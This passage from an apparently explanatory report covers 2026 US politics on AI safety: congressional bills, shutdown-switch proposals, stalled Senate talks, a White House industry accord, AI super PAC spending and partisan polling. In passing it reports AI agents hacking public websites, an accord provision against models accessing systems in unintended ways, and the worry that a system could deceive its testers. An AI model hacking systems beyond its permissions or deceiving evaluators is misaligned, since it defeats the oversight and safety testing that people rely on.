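Some Republicans still broke with Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, said a new warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. Rogers was running in a swing state and may have been thinking of independents. If so, he did not expect concern about AI to hurt him much with Republicans. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax". But he wanted companies to design their own rules first, and said Congress could then write some of them into law.

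Four proposals with Republican sponsors were competing for attention in mid-September:

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Federal government's role |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Enforce rules on published safety frameworks |
| AI evaluation program | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Test advanced AI at the Energy Department, including for loss of control |
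| Kill switch with federal shutdown orders | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a switch in powerful models and let Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Company-controlled kill switch | John Kennedy (R) | Require a switch but leave companies in charge of it |

Hawley avoided presenting his bill as a rebuke to Trump. He said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it." A Republican could vote for the bill on those terms without conceding that the president was wrong. But Hawley and Blumenthal directly rejected Johnson's argument in their letter to congressional leaders. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators called industry-led evaluations insufficient and cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked public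 websites and systems.

In 2024 Lieu had wanted evidence of a specific threat before supporting rules on frontier models, but by 2026 he was promoting a bill that would let the government shut one down. Kennedy's bill would give control of the shutdown switch to the developer instead. The developer could then stop a model that had escaped its control, but the government could not stop a model it considered unsafe if the developer disagreed.

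On September 15, Trahan spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, which also featured Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. She argued for making the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, "out in the open," instead of the national security agencies. Her argument implicitly criticized Trump's June order, which gave the NSA the power to decide which models mattered. The audience could agree that AI companies needed oversight, but Trahan's bill would have blocked some state laws, and Bannon had helped defeat such an attempt in 2025.

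Republican leaders did not treat the warnings as an emergency. Several senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch that Tuesday had included no detailed discussion of AI regulation. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess.

### The Senate negotiations

The negotiators of the proposal most likely to pass Congress in 2026 never published it. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee. Thune and Klobuchar had taken a related bill on AI innovation and accountability through that committee in the previous Congress.

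Rozen described the terms under discussion, citing a Senate aide and lobbyists. Developers would have a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was meeting that duty, and could send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not determine what would count as reasonable.

They were also debating whether the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe. The company would be able to challenge the decision in federal court. The same part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the risks it covered.

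The main elements of SB 1047, which most California Republicans opposed in 2024, were a duty of reasonable care and a way to block dangerous releases. Two years later, a Republican majority leader and a conservative committee chairman, Cruz, were discussing both. Cruz had spent much of 2024 investigating AI safety groups, so his participation is good evidence that a Republican could dislike the AI safety movement and still consider some of its ideas. It also shows how much Republicans wanted preemption, which could not pass the Senate without Democratic votes.

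The talks moved quickly and then stopped:

- On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week.
- A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far it should go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had raised her concerns publicly on September 9.
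- On September 15, Thune said he did not know whether the bill would get "any traction," and Cruz asked whether the two parties could agree.
- On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, described the talks as at a standstill.

Later that day, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). His objection is weak evidence of partisan hostility, because as a committee chairman negotiating another AI bill, he had an obvious reason to stop this one from passing without debate.

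### The disagreement that stopped the bill

The main obstacle was probably the strength of the federal rules that Democrats would get in return for overriding state law. Cantwell wanted strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards," and she objected to preemption if the federal standard was too weak. The only reason Cruz gave for the delay on September 29 was that the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill. The negotiators had published no text, so it is hard to say which clause Cantwell would have needed them to change.

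Her position was reasonable, because California, New York and Illinois already had enforceable laws, and a federal duty that the commerce secretary rarely enforced might protect people less than those laws did. Republicans had reason to worry too. If they accepted government auditors and a power to block releases, a future Democratic administration could use both more aggressively than Trump would.

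Trump suggested on September 14 that he would not sign new rules, which gave senators less reason to make painful concessions on a bill he might veto. But Cantwell had made her objections public five days earlier, so his hoax post did not start the dispute. There was also little time to pass the bill. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short session and other priorities. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy called an AI bill "impossible" before the election and probably afterward too.

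The dispute was mostly an ordinary disagreement about regulation. Klobuchar and Cantwell are both Democrats, but one was negotiating the bill while the other criticized it in public. None of the senators at the center of the dispute argued that AI safety was the other party's issue. Partisan coding may have mattered more at the White House, because the president had just called the danger a hoax and would have found it awkward to sign a law addressing it.

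### The "Super Intelligence" order and the company accord

The meeting that Johnson had wanted took place at the White House on September 29. Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), it asks each company for four layers of control:

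- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' reports

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding," contains no legal penalty, and its outside auditors report to the company's own board. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can penalize a company for breaking its published promises, but the law does not include outside audits. The accord also calls for companies to make sure their models do not hack or gain access to systems "in unintended ways." Such behavior would be close to the early stages of an AI takeover, which Trump had called a hoax fifteen days before he signed the accord.

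Amodei signed four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The administration evidently treated the company as both a danger to military supply chains and a partner on safety in the same week. Amodei had reason to accept the invitation, since declining would have made it easier to portray Anthropic as a partisan opponent.

Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety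 pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it did so only by executive order, a later president could revoke the accord as easily as Trump had revoked Biden's rules.

On the same day, Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, explained that agencies were to use the term and its abbreviation, "SI", in official communications. The order did not change any developer's duties, but it may have confused the argument over safety. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and Bannon had signed a call in 2025 to prohibit such systems. Under the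 order, agencies would use nearly the same word for any AI, including a spam filter.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had proposed their ban on superintelligence in early September, shortly before Coxon resigned. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objected that the ban would cover systems people already use.

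Supporters of a ban think testing and disclosure come too late if a company is building something nobody can control. A published safety framework would not help much if the system it described could deceive its testers. But a ban needs a definition precise enough for a criminal court, and nobody has built the system the ban is meant to prevent. Legislators could define that system by present abilities, which risks banning useful software, or by future ones, which prosecutors might recognize only after the system had caused harm. The United States would also need a way to stop developers in other countries from continuing.

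The moratorium bill may have made it easier for Republicans to reject more modest bills. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, which Sanders and Casar wanted but Obernolte, Hawley and Thune had not proposed. A voter who heard only his answer could easily conclude that every AI safety bill would stop AI development. But the proposed ban could also make audits look moderate, and Bannon also supported the idea, so Democrats were not alone in backing it.

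### Proposals after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November and began planning for January. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the candidates for majority leader on November 19, asking them to put AI safety on their first-day agenda. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had filed a resolution in September to create a Senate select committee on AI, with the power to subpoena executives, their communications and their companies' financial records. Lieu had suggested a bipartisan House committee if Democrats won that chamber.

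A select committee could gather evidence that companies would not volunteer, but it would also add another group of legislators to the argument over who should write the law. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) cited a New York Times report that bipartisan efforts were gaining momentum but committees were fighting over jurisdiction, and went further by concluding that these fights, not policy, were blocking a law. The fights may explain some of the delay in November, but they do not explain the Senate standstill in September, when the Commerce Committee was already in charge and its leading members disagreed about policy.

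Obernolte and Trahan continued to work together after the election and released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department. Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said it should be a priority for the next Congress. Sanders still wanted the full ban. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency," according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

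As of early December, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI safety. Pending bills will expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz will then lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to take it.

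## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress debated these bills, people with a stake in them spent heavily on the congressional elections. AI super PACs had barely existed in earlier elections. By July 2026, the two largest networks had raised more than $200 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Investors and OpenAI's president provided most of one network's money, and Anthropic and its employees provided most of the other's. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans. Two smaller groups campaigned against the industry's political spending.

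### The four networks

Gage's guide and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* identify the people behind each one:

| Network | Main backers or leaders | Committees | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Think Big for Democrats; American Mission for Republicans | Light regulation and one national standard |
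| Public First | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million; employees of several AI companies | Jobs and Democracy for Democrats; Defending Our Values for Republicans | Binding rules on frontier developers |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and two unions of teachers and professors | No separate party arms; it opposed candidates in both parties | Strong safety rules, workers' rights and less industry money in elections |
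| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | No separate party arms; its targets were all Republicans | Making Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit run by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the group from spending this money on elections. Outsiders can't easily judge how much that condition matters. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, and in the second quarter of 2026 it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy. Even if none of that came from Anthropic, using Anthropic's money for public education leaves the group more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

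The two large networks disagree less about policy than their spending suggests. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC his group supports the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act. Carson said federal preemption would be natural if Congress first adopted a comprehensive law. The networks differ mainly over how strict a federal law should be before it replaces state laws.

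### Why the largest networks paid for both parties

Both networks followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked hostile ones, and Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. An AI law would also need votes from both parties to pass the Senate. Public First had another reason to work with both parties, since AI safety advocates were trying to avoid a party label. A separate committee for each party may have helped, because a Republican could benefit from Defending Our Values without sharing a committee with Democrats.

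The spending was also a message to other politicians. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, said Leading the Future was warning legislators that it would attack anyone who pushed AI rules without the industry's input. He said Public First was promising to support those who did.

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI. A candidate could therefore win and owe Public First a favor without having told voters her views on frontier models.

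Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together wanted voters to hear about AI. They tried to make the industry's help lose candidates more votes than it gained them. In North Carolina's 1st District, for example, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on the Republican Laurie Buckhout's primary campaign. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost. If the industry's help hurt candidates often enough, they would start asking the industry to stay away.

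Tomorrow Together was more likely than Public First to give AI regulation a party label, because it attacked only Republicans and wanted Democrats to get the credit. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI, industry-allied group that supports Republicans, did something similar when it ran an ad in Kansas warning that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit."

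### The primary in New York's 12th District

The biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act. The group objected largely to his support for a stricter version of the act than the one Governor Hochul signed. Its Democratic committee, Think Big, paid for ads against Bores, so voters who looked up the sponsor would have found a group that also supported Democrats.

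Pro-safety groups spent $19 million to support Bores, according to Rogelberg, which brought the two sides' total to $27 million. Public First accounted for about $15 million of that, and allied groups probably supplied most of the rest. Total outside spending on the race passed $40 million. In *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, Sataua (2026) called the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

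On June 23 Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third. Neither AI network had spent much for Lasher, but he had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and had been the favorite. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take cues from either of them. He then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

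Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores but not the AI policy he supported. Public First got a likely ally in Congress but could not say, as Kovacevich put it, that it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. He was not neutral, since his group had fought Wiener's bills in California, but Lasher's platform supports Kovacevich's reading. Manhattan Democrats who wanted AI safety rules could vote for either of the top two candidates, so Bores's loss is poor evidence that voters rejected such rules. His defeat may still have frightened legislators elsewhere, few of whom could count on $19 million in support if the industry spent $8 million against them.

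By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it on the Bores race. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

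### How much the AI groups spent

Published totals differ because they include different things. Gage gives $72.3 million, the sum of the independent expenditures that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by November 6. An independent expenditure is money spent on advertising or other efforts to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. The figure excludes unspent money and transfers between committees.

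Gage took it from a tracker run by Transformer (2026), a publication that follows AI politics and divides the groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety." Pro-innovation groups spent $27.9 million and pro-safety groups spent $44.4 million. The pro-safety total combines Public First with the two populist groups, although their strategies conflicted. The industry's critics outspent it in reported campaign spending, partly because Leading the Future held back so much money.

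A second tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), by the tracker's founder, put combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million. About $170 million of that was crypto money, including $64 million on Ohio's Senate race, so the combined total is weak evidence about AI policy. A Bloomberg headline gave $110 million for AI, but the headline alone doesn't explain what that total covers. A count that included issue advertising or payments to party groups would be higher than one limited to independent expenditures.

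### Results in November

Nearly all the candidates the networks backed in safe seats won, which is weak evidence of the networks' influence. The races in the table below are more informative, except Scott Wiener's race for a safe Democratic seat in San Francisco, which is included because he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

| Group | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |
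| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Lost: Susan Collins (Maine Senate), Mike Rogers (Michigan Senate), Ashley Hinson (Iowa Senate), Roger Marshall (Kansas Senate) |

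All five Democrats in the table won, and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. Candidates' party predicted the results much better than the AI policy of the group backing them did.

Florida's 25th District is the clearest example because the usual roles were reversed. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, and Public First spent about $857,000 supporting Singer, his Republican challenger. Moskowitz, the industry's preferred candidate, won by five points, but hardly anyone in Florida is likely to have seen the race as a choice between AI safety and the industry.

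Michigan's Senate race was even harder to read as a contest over AI policy. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $1 million on the Republican, Rogers, although he had called in September for slower AI development. His party evidently mattered more to the group than that position. Guardrails Alliance backed his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, who wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence.

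All six candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together lost, as did all five targeted by Guardrails Alliance, the other populist group. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so there were ten candidates in all. Gage cautions that most of the targets were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, whose defeat a Democratic wave can't explain. But incumbents lose for many reasons, and a single race is not enough to show that AI money had become a political liability.

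### AI and the Democratic wave

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, with two races uncalled, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century* (Curran, 2026) put the party's gain at 44 seats when its count stood at 258. In the Senate, the Democratic caucus will have 56 members and Republicans 44. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. With results this strong, Democrats would have beaten many industry-backed Republicans even if no one had mentioned AI.

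In NBC's exit poll, AI ranked well behind government corruption, the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement as a factor in votes for Congress. 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor, while Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, noted that about 90% said the same of corruption and of the cost of living. The 56% does not measure the importance of AI alone, because the question combined it with data centers, and voters could pick several factors.

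Lundry also described an experiment on question wording that the polling firm TrueDot ran in a survey paid for by OpenAI. TrueDot asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, only 3% named data centers.

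OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but an NBC poll before the election also found 3%, and random assignment makes the effect of the wording hard to dismiss. Many voters evidently cared somewhat about data centers, but few chose a candidate mainly because of them.

Analysts still disagree about what to call the election. Lundry thinks it was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see and vote against. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that voters had punished Trump and his party for supporting data centers. It acknowledged that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats with little contrast to advertise. The two accounts overlap, since both treat higher electricity bills as voters'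 main complaint.

Democrats may still have gained from the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, in a poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group that wanted to show that the issue helped Democrats. Better evidence is an August memo in which Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." Sherrod Brown, who had run ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," beat him by about five points. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by four.

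CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but most of those who did still voted for Republican candidates.

### Votes against data centers and support for safety rules

Voters' opinion of data centers was much clearer. Voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures on them, by Lundry's count, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several news reports counted only 41, with one or two industry wins, but the side that wanted restrictions won nearly all the measures in every count. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings for a data center, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

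Restrictions won more support when a measure directly concerned data centers. They averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers at all, but 51% in votes on measures that only changed planning procedures, such as by adopting township zoning. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring a review and a public hearing for any large industrial project.

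Opposition to data centers also grew with proximity. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters evenly divided over data centers nationally, at 40% each way, but 52% opposed them in their state and 65% in their own town. People worried about catastrophic AI would have less reason to mind a nearby data center more than a distant one, since a model is equally dangerous wherever its developer trains it.

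None of the 47 measures would have required a developer to test a model or report an incident, and their supporters had other concerns. When TrueDot asked what worried voters most about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI, a category that could include lost jobs and deepfakes as well as catastrophe. Some voters may want both fewer data centers and stricter safety rules, but the ballot measures can't show how many. If a town blocks a data center, the company may build it in the next county and train the same model there.

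CBS News found that 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, as Lundry reported. With majorities of both parties opposed, opposition to data centers had not become a purely Democratic cause among voters. The parties' images may still have changed, since Trump had praised data centers and Democrats with hard-line positions on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

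Reporters sometimes treated data centers and AI safety as one issue. Curi listed Matt Little, a Minnesota Democrat, among the candidates who could enlarge the AI safety movement's bloc in Congress, but the positions she attributed to him were bans on data center construction and on the industry's non-disclosure agreements. Little might support testing rules for frontier models if elected, but his campaign would be weak evidence of that. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, likewise saw no single Democratic mandate on AI.

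### Pro-safety members in the new Congress

The number of pro-safety members depends on who qualifies. If members qualify by having Public First's support, the races in the table added four House Democrats (Wiener, Rutinel, Brooks and Poindexter) and no Republicans. All four of the network's Republican House candidates in those races lost, and Ricketts was already a senator.

Judging candidates by their stated positions gives a similar result. It adds El-Sayed in the Senate and Lasher, whose Manhattan district reliably elects Democrats, and removes Rogers, a potential Republican ally. Both tests are rough, because a candidate can accept a network's help for many reasons and Public First's ads seldom committed anyone to an AI policy.

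Public First set out to build support in both parties, but its new allies from the contested races are all Democrats. The Democratic wave probably explains most of that imbalance, since Republicans supported by the industry lost alongside those supported by Public First's network. The defeats aren't evidence that Republican voters rejected candidates for favoring AI safety. Still, Josh Hawley and the few other Republicans who want binding rules gained no allies within their party from these races, while the Democrats who agree with them gained several in theirs.

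## How far voters and members of Congress divide by party

In polls from 2025 and 2026, Democratic voters were usually somewhat more worried about AI than Republican voters, but majorities of both parties wanted safety rules for the most advanced models. Members of Congress were much further apart in their public statements about AI. The two kinds of evidence aren't fully comparable, because pollsters asked voters about particular rules, while the news outlet NOTUS counted members' views on AI in general.

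The party gap on a question is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who gave a certain answer. Pollsters differ in whom they count as members of each party. Pew Research Center, for instance, includes independents who lean toward a party, and Politico has grouped people by their 2024 vote. Small differences between the party gaps in different polls therefore mean little.

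### Concern about AI

Pew has asked three relevant questions more than once and published the answers by party. The first series in the table comes mainly from Anderson and Bishop, whose latest survey, in June 2025, had 5,023 respondents. The other two come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults.

| Answer | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
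|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | mid-40s | 31% |
| | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The 2021 figure for Republicans is approximate because Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) put them about 15 points above Democrats in both 2021 and 2023.

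Republicans were the more worried party under Biden. Trump's return to office can't explain most of the rise in concern among Democrats, because 15 of the 20 points came by 2023. It may help explain the change among Republicans, whose concern fell by nine points between 2023 and his first months back in office. Wider use of chatbots could also have reassured some people, though it evidently didn't reassure Democrats. Pew's next reading, in June 2026, was 52% for all adults, up from 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center (2026)). That total could have stayed steady while the parties moved in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that concern within each party stayed level.

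A September 2026 Politico poll asked more than 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance. Overall, 17% of Americans were "almost certain" that AI could do so, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give that answer.

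The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and found a wider gap between the parties on the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Most people in both parties said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The survey took place ten days after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, but it can't show whether he widened the gap because there are no earlier results for the same question.

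### Trust in the government to regulate AI

Pew found that in 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to have little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to feel that way.

The obvious reason is that Trump had replaced Biden. Pew didn't specify an administration, and most respondents probably pictured the current one. A Republican in 2024 might have expected Biden's officials to regulate too much or to use AI rules for censorship, while a Democrat in 2026 might have expected Trump's officials to regulate too little. Both would have told Pew that they lacked confidence, although they wanted opposite policies.

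Anderson and Bishop's figures on the European Union support this explanation. In a survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked about the EU, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted it. Democrats had apparently lost faith in the US government rather than in AI regulation itself.

Mentioning the president widens the gap further. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, just after Trump's hoax post. It found that 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans, a gap of 36 points. But when the same people chose between safety and innovation as their priority for AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety.

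Many of those Republicans did not think Trump shared their priority. 42% of Republicans said he cared most about innovation, and 28% said safety. Some may not have seen his post, and "safety" can mean protecting children from chatbots as well as preventing catastrophe. Still, there is little sign that Republican voters saw safety as a Democratic position by mid-September.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. When polls let people reject both parties, many did. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on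 AI policy, and about four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to deal with AI.

### Safety testing before release

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), the pro-regulation group that had polled Californians on SB 1047, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, just after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). AIPI asked about testing in many ways and, on many of the proposals, gave respondents arguments from both supporters and critics.

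| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government tests for national security risks, which the federal government "has been working with" companies to arrange | 56% | 65% | R+9 |
| Support a formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | R+2 |
| Support a bill in Congress requiring companies to test before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 84% | 83% | D+1 |
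| Prefer required review to voluntary review | 70% | 62% | D+8 |
| Prefer formal review, like that for new drugs, to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | D+12 |
| Prefer a focus on safety review to a focus on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | D+12 |

AIPI put its margin of error at 4.2 points for the whole sample. The margin is larger for each party alone, so a gap between the parties has to reach about 10 points before it is clearly more than chance. Only the last two gaps in the table are that large. Support was above 50% in both parties on every question, so even those two gaps were between a large majority and a somewhat smaller one.

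Republicans were more favorable than Democrats when AIPI linked testing to the Trump administration's current work, and Democrats were 16 points more favorable to a bill in Congress than to that work. This is the pattern a party cue would produce, but AIPI didn't vary the wording at random, and the proposals differed in other ways. For example, the bill would have companies do the testing, which could appeal to people who don't trust any government to do it.

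AIPI also asked whether the government should focus more on safety review or on "AI opportunity," by avoiding new review requirements and helping companies develop AI quickly. The "AI opportunity" option was close to Vice President Vance's slogan. Republicans chose safety review by 62% to 23%, which suggests that any cues from party leaders had not persuaded most Republican voters by June.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, also found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac did not publish party splits for the poll, but even if the other 14% had all been Republicans, about half of Republicans would still have supported the standards.

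People can support testing in principle without supporting a particular bill. Most respondents won't have thought about who would pay for a test, how long it would take or what would happen to a model that failed. Lawmakers have to settle those questions, which are more divisive than the principle.

### Slowing down despite China

A majority of Harris voters supported a pause in AI development, but a majority of Trump voters did not. In Politico's September poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development, while 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building it for its benefits. The 14-point gap on a pause was not much larger than the 10-point gap on the danger itself.

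Competition with China is probably part of the reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quoted Politico's finding that many Americans, particularly Trump's voters, wanted to keep a lead over China and other countries. Respondents overall were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. AP-NORC also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important.

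Voters were much less divided in a Fox News poll from December 2025. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution. But Fox's respondents could choose caution without accepting that the United States might fall behind, whereas Politico asked people to accept that possibility.

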